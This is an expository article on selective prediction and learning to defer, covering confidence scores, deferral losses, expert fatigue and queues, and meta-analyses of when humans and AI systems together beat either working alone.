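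The guarantees become useful with thousands of labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv started with an image classifier that made errors on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Using about 5,000 labelled images and $\delta=0.001$, they guaranteed an error rate below 1%. On about 5,000 other images, the system kept 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. Coverage is lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, limiting wrong first guesses to 2% reduced coverage to only 26% with the better of their two models.

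The method doesn't need calibrated confidence. If the score ranks answers badly, the statistical bound still holds, but coverage drops, or the search ends with a bound above the target. The method also can't combine a low error rate with high coverage when the model is weak. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied it in *When should we trust the annotation?* to identifying molecules from mass spectra, the patterns that a molecule's fragments leave in an instrument. Their main model ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of spectra, so they could guarantee a low error rate for only a small fraction of them. When they counted an answer as right if the molecule was anywhere in the top 20, and set the target error rate at 50%, coverage reached 87%. But the model's error rate without any selection was 52%, so the target was barely stricter.

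The guarantee holds only if the new cases are drawn from the same population as the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of the claims that an insurer's system keeps are for spoiled food, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are for hail damage, with an error rate of 11%. The selective risk is 2%. If half of the kept claims are for hail after a hailstorm, the risk rises to 6%, even though the error rate for each kind of claim is unchanged. To notice the rise, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of the claims that the system decides alone.

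### Where the confidence comes from

An image classifier outputs a number for each category, and the largest can serve as its confidence score. This simple score is hard to beat. Geifman and El-Yaniv set aside the 40% of ImageNet images with the lowest confidence and measured the error rate on the rest. It was 10% with this score and more than 20% with a method that reruns the network with parts switched off at random and measures how much the output varies.

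The score has to measure uncertainty about the decision itself. Jürgens and colleagues' model first predicts a molecule's structural features, then looks for the best match in a list of candidates. Uncertainty about the features was almost useless for predicting errors, because several candidates can share the same features. Uncertainty about which candidate was right predicted errors much better. Similarly, software may assign high confidence to its reading of an invoice but have no good basis for deciding whether the policy covers it.

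For language models there are three common scores:

- Token probability uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. It costs almost nothing, but it depends on phrasing as well as truth, since a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same fact.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes after its answer when the prompt asks for one. Users can read it directly, but models tend to state high numbers whether they are right or wrong.
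- Agreement among samples is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match. Eight samples cost about eight times as much as one answer, and matching is hard to define for an essay. A model that has learned a false fact may also repeat it all eight times.

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the three on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. They had trained the model to answer correctly on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, using a version that withholds some of the necessary paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

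| Confidence score | Similar questions | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Token probability | 56.0% | 49.7% |
| Agreement among eight samples | 78.5% | 71.8% |

Agreement was much better than stated confidence at identifying the answers likely to be wrong. Stated confidence was close to useless on the similar questions, where accuracy was 42% on the most confident half of the answers and only a few points higher on the most confident tenth. Larger models may be better at stating their confidence, so the gap between the two methods may not be the same size for them.

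### Training a model to rank its own answers

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues try to make a model's stated confidence more accurate through training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stating low confidence when guessing does not increase the reward. An earlier method, RLCR, subtracts from this reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which rewards calibration.

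Luo and colleagues' method, RLSR, rewards ranking instead. It pools 1,536 answers to 48 questions and ranks them by stated confidence. A right answer gains a number of points that depends on its rank, and a wrong answer at the same rank loses the same number. The points come from the risk–coverage curve. In the ten-prediction example, an error at rank 5 adds 1/5 to the risk when the system keeps five predictions, 1/6 when it keeps six, and so on down to 1/10. These add up to 0.85, so an answer at rank 5 gains or loses 0.85 points. The number falls from 2.93 at rank 1 to 0.1 at rank 10, so a confident error loses far more points than an unconfident one.

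After this training, Qwen2.5-7B got 66% of its most confident tenth of answers right on HotPotQA, compared with 53.5% after RLCR. The improvement was smaller for a model trained on mathematics, which got 79% right against 77%. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the other methods, so the gain came mostly from ranking answers better by confidence. On questions that the models from all three training methods all got right or all got wrong, RLSR's average stated confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. With the usual reward, these averages were 1.00 and 0.98. Some of the improvement on HotPotQA may be luck. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test five times with some randomness in the answers, RLSR's lead over RLCR in AURC shrank from 0.07 to 0.03, which was still more than the variation between runs.

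RLSR's stated confidence was also less calibrated than RLCR's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 24 points, compared with 5 for RLCR. The same split appears in medicine. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) averaged the outputs of two models that detect abnormal cells, using a set of 917 images. Accuracy hardly changed and calibration got slightly worse, but the share of images that the system could keep before its first error rose from 18% to 73%. That figure is fragile because it depends entirely on where the single most confident error falls. AURC provides more persuasive evidence, since it fell by about half overall and improved in all five parts of the data. Even so, the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells, while the better single model missed 10. Selective risk does not reflect this difference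 if it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each.

Luo and colleagues also tested their models, trained on HotPotQA, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the models answered with 57% to 59% accuracy. They aimed for 75% accuracy on the kept questions. They chose each threshold on about 1,270 questions and applied it to as many new ones, without a statistical guarantee. RLCR kept under 2% of the questions. It got 17 of 21 right (81%) on the first set but 13 of 18 (72%) on the second, missing the target. RLSR got 79% both times, on 38 questions. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since a system with a true accuracy of 75% would do at least as well on 38 questions about 36% of the time. A hospital using RLSR would still have to send the other 97% of questions to a doctor.

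### Unequal errors

A lower average risk can hide a higher risk for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction on five datasets where models are known to rely on misleading shortcuts. In one, the model detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model learns to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet.

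On all five datasets, average accuracy improved as the models set more cases aside. But on photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the worst-off group. On a language task, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 65% to 75% when the models set aside half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

To see how a higher confidence threshold can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another, suppose each answer is scored as its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the answers with scores near zero and leaves the two tails. If the scores in a large group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centred on 1, and those in a small group form a curve of the same width centred on −0.5, accuracy with no threshold is 84%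 in the large group and 31% in the small one. With a threshold of 1, it is 96% and 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general shape, a higher threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

One remedy is to make the model about equally accurate for every group before it sets anything aside. Jones and colleagues did this by training models to do well on whichever group they were least accurate for, and setting cases aside then raised accuracy for all groups. But this requires group labels in the training data, which hospitals and insurers may lack or be unwilling to collect. It also doesn't ensure that the system decides the same share of cases from each group. If a system sets aside most cases from one group, those people may wait longer for a decision, even if the decisions are good.

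### The person who receives the case

A second objection, which applies even when every group does equally well, is that selective risk doesn't measure whether a person does better on the referred cases. In the ten-prediction example, a system that keeps seven predictions sends those ranked 8, 9 and 10 to a person. The AI was right about one of these three. If the person is also right about only one, the referrals have taken up time without improving accuracy, yet the selective risk is still 14%. This could easily happen with a blurred scan, which is hard for people and AI alike.

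Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that human experts handle the rejected medical cases. That is reasonable where the expert is nearly always right or can order another test. In other cases, the threshold has to be set to account for the person's own errors, and even then it can't identify the cases where the person would help most. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right on each of two claims, while a person would have a 95% chance on one and a 50% chance on the other. The confidence score reflects only the AI's chance of being right, so both claims get the same score and the system hands over both or neither, whatever the threshold.

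## How can a system learn when a person would do better?

Learning to defer trains the system on the person's past answers as well as the correct answers, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right on each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model learns that it is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A selective predictor, which defers whenever it is uncertain, would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

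### The deferral loss and the best rule

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to a case $x$, $m$ the person's answer and $y$ the right one. As in selective prediction, $g(x)$ is 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it defers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss as

$$L(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,g(x)+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,(1-g(x))\big],$$

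where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps. The second, which selective risk leaves out, counts the person's errors on the cases it defers.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and $q(x)$ the probability that the person is right. The loss is lowest if the system defers to the person whenever $q(x)$ is higher than $p(x)$. Here is how that rule compares with a confidence threshold of 0.7 on two imaginary insurance claims.

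| Claim | AI's chance | Handler's chance | Threshold of 0.7 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail damage | 0.60 | 0.50 | Defer | Keep |
| Theft | 0.90 | 0.98 | Keep | Defer |

Over 100 claims of each kind, the threshold leads to 50 + 10 = 60 expected errors and the best rule to 40 + 2 = 42. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because any threshold low enough to keep the hail claims also keeps the theft claims.

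The loss can also include a cost $c$ for asking. Deferring is then worthwhile only if the handler's advantage exceeds $c/w$, as in the cost formula for a fallible person. With $c=5$, deferring the theft claims is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 62.5. Madras and colleagues proved that abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case of deferral in which the person's loss is constant.

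The handler may be better at theft claims because they can phone the police and the software can't. The system doesn't have access to what the police say, so $q(x)$ is the handler's average accuracy over all claims that look the same to the software, and this average is enough to decide who should take the claim.

The rule also affects fairness. If a judge is less accurate about one group of defendants, a model that is unsure about that group would make the system less fair by deferring those cases to the judge. Madras and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that penalizes differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, measured on the whole system's decisions, including the person's.

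### A loss that training can minimise

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But if the loss is the number of errors, a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged, because every answer and every deferral stays the same. The loss then doesn't show which direction to take. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that changes with small adjustments. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the original loss.

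Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. For a task with ten categories, the network has eleven outputs, which a standard function called softmax turns into positive shares that add up to 1. If $\pi_y$ is the share for the right answer and $\pi_\perp$ the share for deferral, the loss on a training case is

$$-\log \pi_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log \pi_\perp(x).$$

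The first term falls as the right answer's share rises. The second falls as deferral's share rises, but it applies only when the person was right. If both the person and some category are right, the two compete for share. Averaged over many cases that look the same, the surrogate is lowest when

$$\pi_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+q(x)},\qquad \pi_\perp=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}.$$

For the hail claims, the AI's best answer gets a share of 0.60/1.50 = 0.40 and deferral gets 0.50/1.50 = 0.33, so the system handles them itself. For the theft claims, the shares are 0.45 and 0.49, so it defers to a person. The denominator is the same for every option, so the best choice always gets the largest share. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, and it was the first consistent one for tasks with more than two categories.

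An alternative is to train an ordinary model, train a second one to predict when the person is right, and compare their estimates. This also works with unlimited data and flexible enough models. Mozannar and Sontag object that a limited model should specialise in the cases that the person gets wrong. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only separate the categories with a straight line. Training the model alone aims to minimise errors across both groups, so the line probably separates the categories well in neither. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the line can fit the smaller one. Specialising helps less when the model is a large network that can fit both groups.

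### Estimating the person's accuracy

The formula $\pi_\perp/(1-\pi_\perp)$ converts a deferral share into the person's chance of being right. For the theft claims, the exact share gives the correct value, 0.98. But an imperfectly trained network might give deferral a share of 0.6, which converts to an impossible 150%. Such an estimate is useless for comparing the person's advantage with the cost of asking.

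Verma and Nalisnick's *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) addresses this problem by replacing the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no estimators, one for each category and one for whether the person will be right. Each gives a number between 0 and 1, so the last one can serve directly as an estimate of $q(x)$.

However, the category estimates no longer have to add up to 1. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that several categories can each get more than 0.5 before training has converged. The highest of them is then a poor estimate of the model's accuracy, so the comparison with the person can be wrong even if the estimate for the person is good.

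### Deferral for a finished model

A company that rents a language model from a supplier usually can't retrain it to suit its own staff. It can instead use a post-hoc method, which leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to defer to a person. In the simplest version that Madras and colleagues tried, a yes-or-no model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the system learns two thresholds from past cases. It answers no below the lower threshold, answers yes above the upper one and defers in between.

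The thresholds can account for the person's overall accuracy, but they still treat two cases with the same score alike. To tell those cases apart, the deferral rule needs to use the case itself as well as the score. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) analyse a general version in which the finished model is one of several workers. A router learns to send each case to the worker with the lowest expected cost, which can include errors and the expense of using that worker. Using a finished model is convenient, but the model can't specialise in the cases that people get wrong.

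### More than one expert

If a model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan and three radiologists have chances of 65%, 75% and 80%, the scan should go to the radiologist with the 80% chance. Montreuil and colleagues show that the obvious way to learn this, giving the network one deferral output per expert, causes problems as the number of experts grows.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right and one expert has an 80% chance. At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, the model's share is 0.50 and the expert's is 0.44. With eight such experts, the best decision is still to use the model, but its share shrinks to 0.12 and each expert's to 0.11, a difference that a network could easily get wrong. Cases that many experts get right also have too much influence on training. If six of the eight are right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training,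 even though such cases tend to be easy.

Mao and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for systems that can defer to several experts. The usual consistency guarantee assumes that the network can represent any function. Some of their surrogates also have a guarantee for more limited networks. If some network of the given type could make the deferral loss zero, minimising the surrogate finds one that does. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate and the one-vs-all version both lack this guarantee.

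Even so, one of Mao and colleagues' surrogates did badly when Montreuil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs in ten categories, with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts who made overlapping mistakes. The system got 70% right, while an ordinary classifier with no experts got 91%. The system's own classifier got about 10% right, no better than guessing, so most of the right answers came from the experts. This surrogate gives a network only weak corrections when the network assigns little probability to the correct options, so training can stall. Consistency is a property of the loss's minimum, and doesn't ensure that training reaches it.

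Montreuil and colleagues' method uses an ordinary classifier and a separate yes-or-no estimator for each expert. It is close to the two-model approach that Mozannar and Sontag had criticised, except that the parts share a network and train together. It got 92% right however many experts there were, and it also did best with recorded answers from 5, 10 or 20 people. But Montreuil and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and on the photographs the method gained only about one percentage point over using no experts. On a dataset about forest types, the system got 93.4% right and its classifier alone got 94.1%, so deferring seems to have lowered accuracy there.

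### Who the experts in the experiments are

Most of this theory assumes that experts have answered every training case, never change and are always available. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, though mostly in simulation. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts and recorded human labels. The experiments below on fatigue, drift, capacity and queues use simulated experts, other AI models or recorded answers. None of them had people answer cases live as the system assigned them.

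Recorded answers contain real human mistakes, but the people who gave them weren't seeing only the hardest cases, which might have tired them faster or made them more careful.

### Few answers from the person

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that standard methods for learning when to defer to an expert train on every expert's answer to every case, although some variants need fewer answers. But a hospital may have hundreds of thousands of labelled X-rays, of which any one radiologist has read only a few hundred.

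With 200 answers from someone who is right 90% of the time, the margin of error on their overall accuracy is about 4 percentage points. If the answers cover ten kinds of case equally, the margin for each kind is about 13 points, which is too wide to detect the handler's 8-point advantage on theft claims. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to make some of the same mistakes. Pooling should help find cases that are hard for everyone, but it can't show what one person is unusually good at.

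Another approach is to get more out of incomplete records. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and an extra piece of information to buy for that expert. Buying every piece for every training case would be expensive, so many results are missing. The method uses one expert, whose results are always known, as a reference. It then estimates each option's error rate separately for the cases the reference expert got right and the cases it got wrong.

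For example, suppose an option is wrong on 10% of the cases that the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Every record improves the estimate of the reference's error rate, even if the paid information is missing. With a fixed budget for information, buying some of it for more cases usually worked better than buying all of it for fewer. The same approach might make better use of scarce human answers, with the AI as the reference, but the experiments didn't test that.

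### Experts who tire

In a study of mammogram reading, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use this result to check FALCON, a system that tracks how many cases the expert has handled. If an expert gets 95% right for the first 40 cases and 60% afterwards, the system shouldn't fill those 40 with cases where the expert is only slightly better than the AI.

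FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. It receives a reward for each right answer, and a penalty that adjusts itself during training keeps the number of deferrals within a set range. The simulated experts warm up, then tire, and recover only between sessions. One starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after handling 5% of the session's images, and then declines along an S-shaped curve towards 70%.

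The table shows accuracy on photographs in 100 categories, averaged over all levels of coverage. The systems had not specifically trained for the fatigue patterns.

| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best of four other deferral methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Tires gradually | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Tires rapidly | 71.7% | 67.5% |

When the expert stayed accurate, splitting the cases between the expert and the AI was no better than giving them all to one or the other. With experts who tired, intermediate splits did better than either.

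The main weakness of the test is that a simulated expert is as likely to misread an easy image as a hard one. The system can therefore learn when the AI is weak and when the expert is tired, but not which images the expert reads well, which learning to defer was originally meant to discover. This may also explain why two of the other methods, designed to adapt to an unfamiliar expert from a small sample of answers, did no better overall than simpler ones, since there was little to learn about the individual expert apart from fatigue. Even the check against the mammogram study applied that study's rate of decline to a simulated expert reading images of colon tissue.

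### Experts whose skill drifts

FALCON assumes that fatigue follows a particular pattern, but people can also improve with practice or recover after lunch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes the deferral rule depend on time, so that it compares the model's accuracy with the person's at that moment. One version of the system learns a separate deferral output for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and includes whether the person's last observed answer was right.

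Three simulated experts were based on people whose accuracy had changed over a session of labelling CIFAR-10 photographs. Compared with an otherwise similar system that ignored time, the recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for one expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third.

Mou and colleagues then replayed the 200 answers that each person had actually given. This is a better test, because real people find some photographs harder than others. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The simulation's simplified mistakes therefore don't seem to have produced the gains. But the replay covered only 600 answers to easy photographs, from people the researchers had selected because their accuracy drifted.

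On chest X-rays, the system's average AUROC for detecting 14 findings rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The expert was a simulated radiologist over a working week, with the drift exaggerated to make differences between methods easier to see.

Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered somewhat more when the expert had an unexpected bad spell. An employer might therefore get most of the benefit by using a typical fatigue curve, without tracking each employee's mistakes from hour to hour. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and using a typical curve would reduce that risk.

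### Limited time and growing queues

Even a tireless expert can handle only so many cases. Here are the hail and theft claims again, with two more.

| Claim | AI's chance | Handler's chance | Handler's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail damage | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Theft | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Fire | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Flood | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

With unlimited time, the handler should take the theft, fire and flood claims. If they have time for only one claim in four, they should take the flood claim. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule under such limits is to subtract a fixed "shadow price" from each worker's expected accuracy and choose the worker with the highest result. A shadow price of 0.2 for the handler would leave them with just the flood claim. The shadow price plays the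 same role as $c/w$ in the cost formula, but it depends on how scarce the handler's time is rather than on their wages.

Nobody knows the accuracies or the prices in advance. Wu and colleagues' system estimates the accuracies as results come in, and penalises any worker who has recently had more than their share of cases. In one experiment, it divided images between a neural network and one person, whose answers came from an existing dataset. It made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of the workload they tested. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and across their datasets the combination didn't always beat the better worker alone. Their version also fixes each worker's share exactly, so a person with a 50% share gets half the cases even if the AI is better at most of them.

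Fixing the share of cases sent to people doesn't determine how long a case waits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that passes questions to experts through a queue. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should defer any question that the model has less than a 75% chance (1 − 0.25) of answering correctly.

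Now suppose it is the last round and $b$ questions are already waiting. A new one has to wait for $b+1$ reviews, which take $(b+1)/0.35$ rounds on average, and the current round is free. The threshold is then

$$1-0.25-0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35}-1\right).$$

The confidence threshold is 69% if the queue is empty and 35% if four questions are waiting. In earlier rounds, a deferral may also delay later questions, which can lower the threshold further. A threshold that works well when the queue is short can therefore be much too high when it is long.

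Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, however long the queue, while Zhang and colleagues assume that experts tire but leave out waiting. In a busy clinic, fatigue and waiting would probably occur together, and each is a reason to defer to experts less as the day goes on.

### When only deferred cases bring feedback

Often nobody checks the model's answers that a system accepts, so the system learns only from the cases it defers. In Saketos and colleagues' model, those results also arrive late, after the case has reached the front of the queue. The missing results for accepted answers can also bias any measurement of the system's performance.

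A run of lucky answers can then do lasting damage. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at some confidence level, and the system should defer to a person whenever the model's accuracy is below 69%. The chance is about one in three that at least four of the first five reviewed answers are right. The system would then estimate the model's accuracy at 80% or more and stop deferring those questions, so it would get no more reviews that could correct the mistake. An unlucky run does less harm because the system keeps deferring, and the new reviews correct the estimate.

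Saketos and colleagues therefore base decisions on a cautious lower bound for the model's accuracy. Four right answers out of five give a bound of only about 2% in a run of 100,000 questions, so the system keeps asking until it has much more evidence. This can be too cautious, and a variant with a less strict bound had lower costs in every experiment.

The experiments used two small language models and measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers to the same question. On medical exam questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly. When all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the less strict learning method, where excess loss is the loss beyond that of a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. On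 mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better, this rule worked about as well as the more cautious learning method.

Changes in the person are also hard to notice. Mou and colleagues point out that once a system stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Wu and colleagues' fixed shares happen to avoid this problem because every worker keeps receiving some cases.

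Dang and colleagues solve this problem by making a small proportion of choices at random. Their method also works when experts come and go, and it requires feedback only on whether the chosen option was right. Under certain assumptions, its total excess loss after $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average excess loss per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

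Choosing at random between the doctor and the AI means that some patients get a decision from the party the system considers worse, which a hospital may find hard to justify. A doctor could instead give a second opinion on a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. The hospital could then learn much of the same information without taking any case away from the party the system considers better, but this would use some of the doctor's limited time.

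## When does dividing the work beat the better of the two working alone?

Sending a case to the other party helps only if that party would get it right and the first would get it wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases and a person on 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so oracle assignment, which always picks a party that would be right if there is one, reaches 94%. If the person also fails wherever the AI does, oracle assignment reaches only 80%, the same as the AI alone.

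If their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, the AI and the person disagree on 38% of cases. The AI is right in 24% of all cases and the person in the other 14%. Always following the AI therefore settles 63% of the disagreements correctly, and any other rule has to do better than that to beat the AI alone. Tossing a coin instead would lower overall accuracy to 75%.

### What the experiments found

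*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, each comparing the pair with whichever did better alone. The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

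| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI systems did worse than the better of the two working alone, although they did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

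The most striking result is the difference between tasks where people were stronger and tasks where the AI was stronger. One group of researchers gave people advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had followed its advice every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

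The analysis is weak evidence about routing. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is compatible with a large gain or a substantial loss. The experiments also predate today's models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23.

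*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis of generative AI that uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. So better AI has not eliminated this shortfall, at least in peer-reviewed experiments, which lag behind the newest models.

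Pairs that divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, did better against this standard than pairs that didn't (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence for dividing work, because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

### Participants who never found out the answer

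People may also have done badly because they had little chance to learn to recognize when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

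Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Pairs beat the better party working alone by 0.30 when they had both explanations and feedback, but did worse by 0.31 when they had explanations without feedback. An explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback gives people a way to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The positive figure is uncertain because it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the result. Feedback is also slow or missing in many jobs. For example, a claims handler who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake.

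### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what a pair needs on yes-or-no questions. Assume that the pair keeps any answer on which both parties agree. It then beats both of them only if two conditions hold:

- When the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
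- When it follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Compared with the AI alone, each time the pair follows the person instead, it gains a right answer if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong. The pair beats the AI if the gains outnumber the losses. The same argument applies to beating the person, starting with the person's answers and counting the times the pair follows the AI instead.

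Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three, clinicians with the AI did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who disagreed with it and kept their own answer were wrong more often than right.

Two of the studies show the difference:

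| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 80% |
| Clinician right when keeping their answer against the AI | 202 of 440 | 954 of 1,205 |
| AI right when the clinician switched to its answer | 46 of 67 | 827 of 1,367 |

In the four failures, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by ignoring the AI when it was right. On the knee scans, radiologists kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The imbalance was similar in the other three studies. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, nevertheless call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. All four studies used a simulated AI, and people may treat a real one differently.

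### No free lunch

Even if people are poor at settling disagreements, a fixed rule such as following whoever is more confident can't be relied on to do it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions on which each party states a perfectly calibrated probability. A rule turns these probabilities into one answer, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate overall than the *less* accurate party. The only rules that meet this low standard follow the same party every time, except where another party is completely certain.

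In a small example adapted from their proof, an insurer has 32 claims of three kinds, and the AI and a handler each estimate the chance that a claim is valid.

| Number of claims | Truth | AI's estimate | Handler's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Invalid | 90% | 40% |
| 27 | Valid | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | Valid | 100% | 40% |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 claims that the AI rates at 90%, 27 are valid, and of the 5 that the handler rates at 40%, 2 are valid. The AI approves everything and makes 3 errors, while the handler refuses 5 claims and makes 2. On the invalid claims, the AI is 90% sure that they are valid and the handler is only 60% sure that they are not, so following the more confident party means approving them, which results in 3 errors.

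Suppose we add 32 more claims with the roles of the AI and the handler swapped. Over all 64 claims, the AI and the handler would make 5 errors each, and the rule would make 6, one more than either makes alone.

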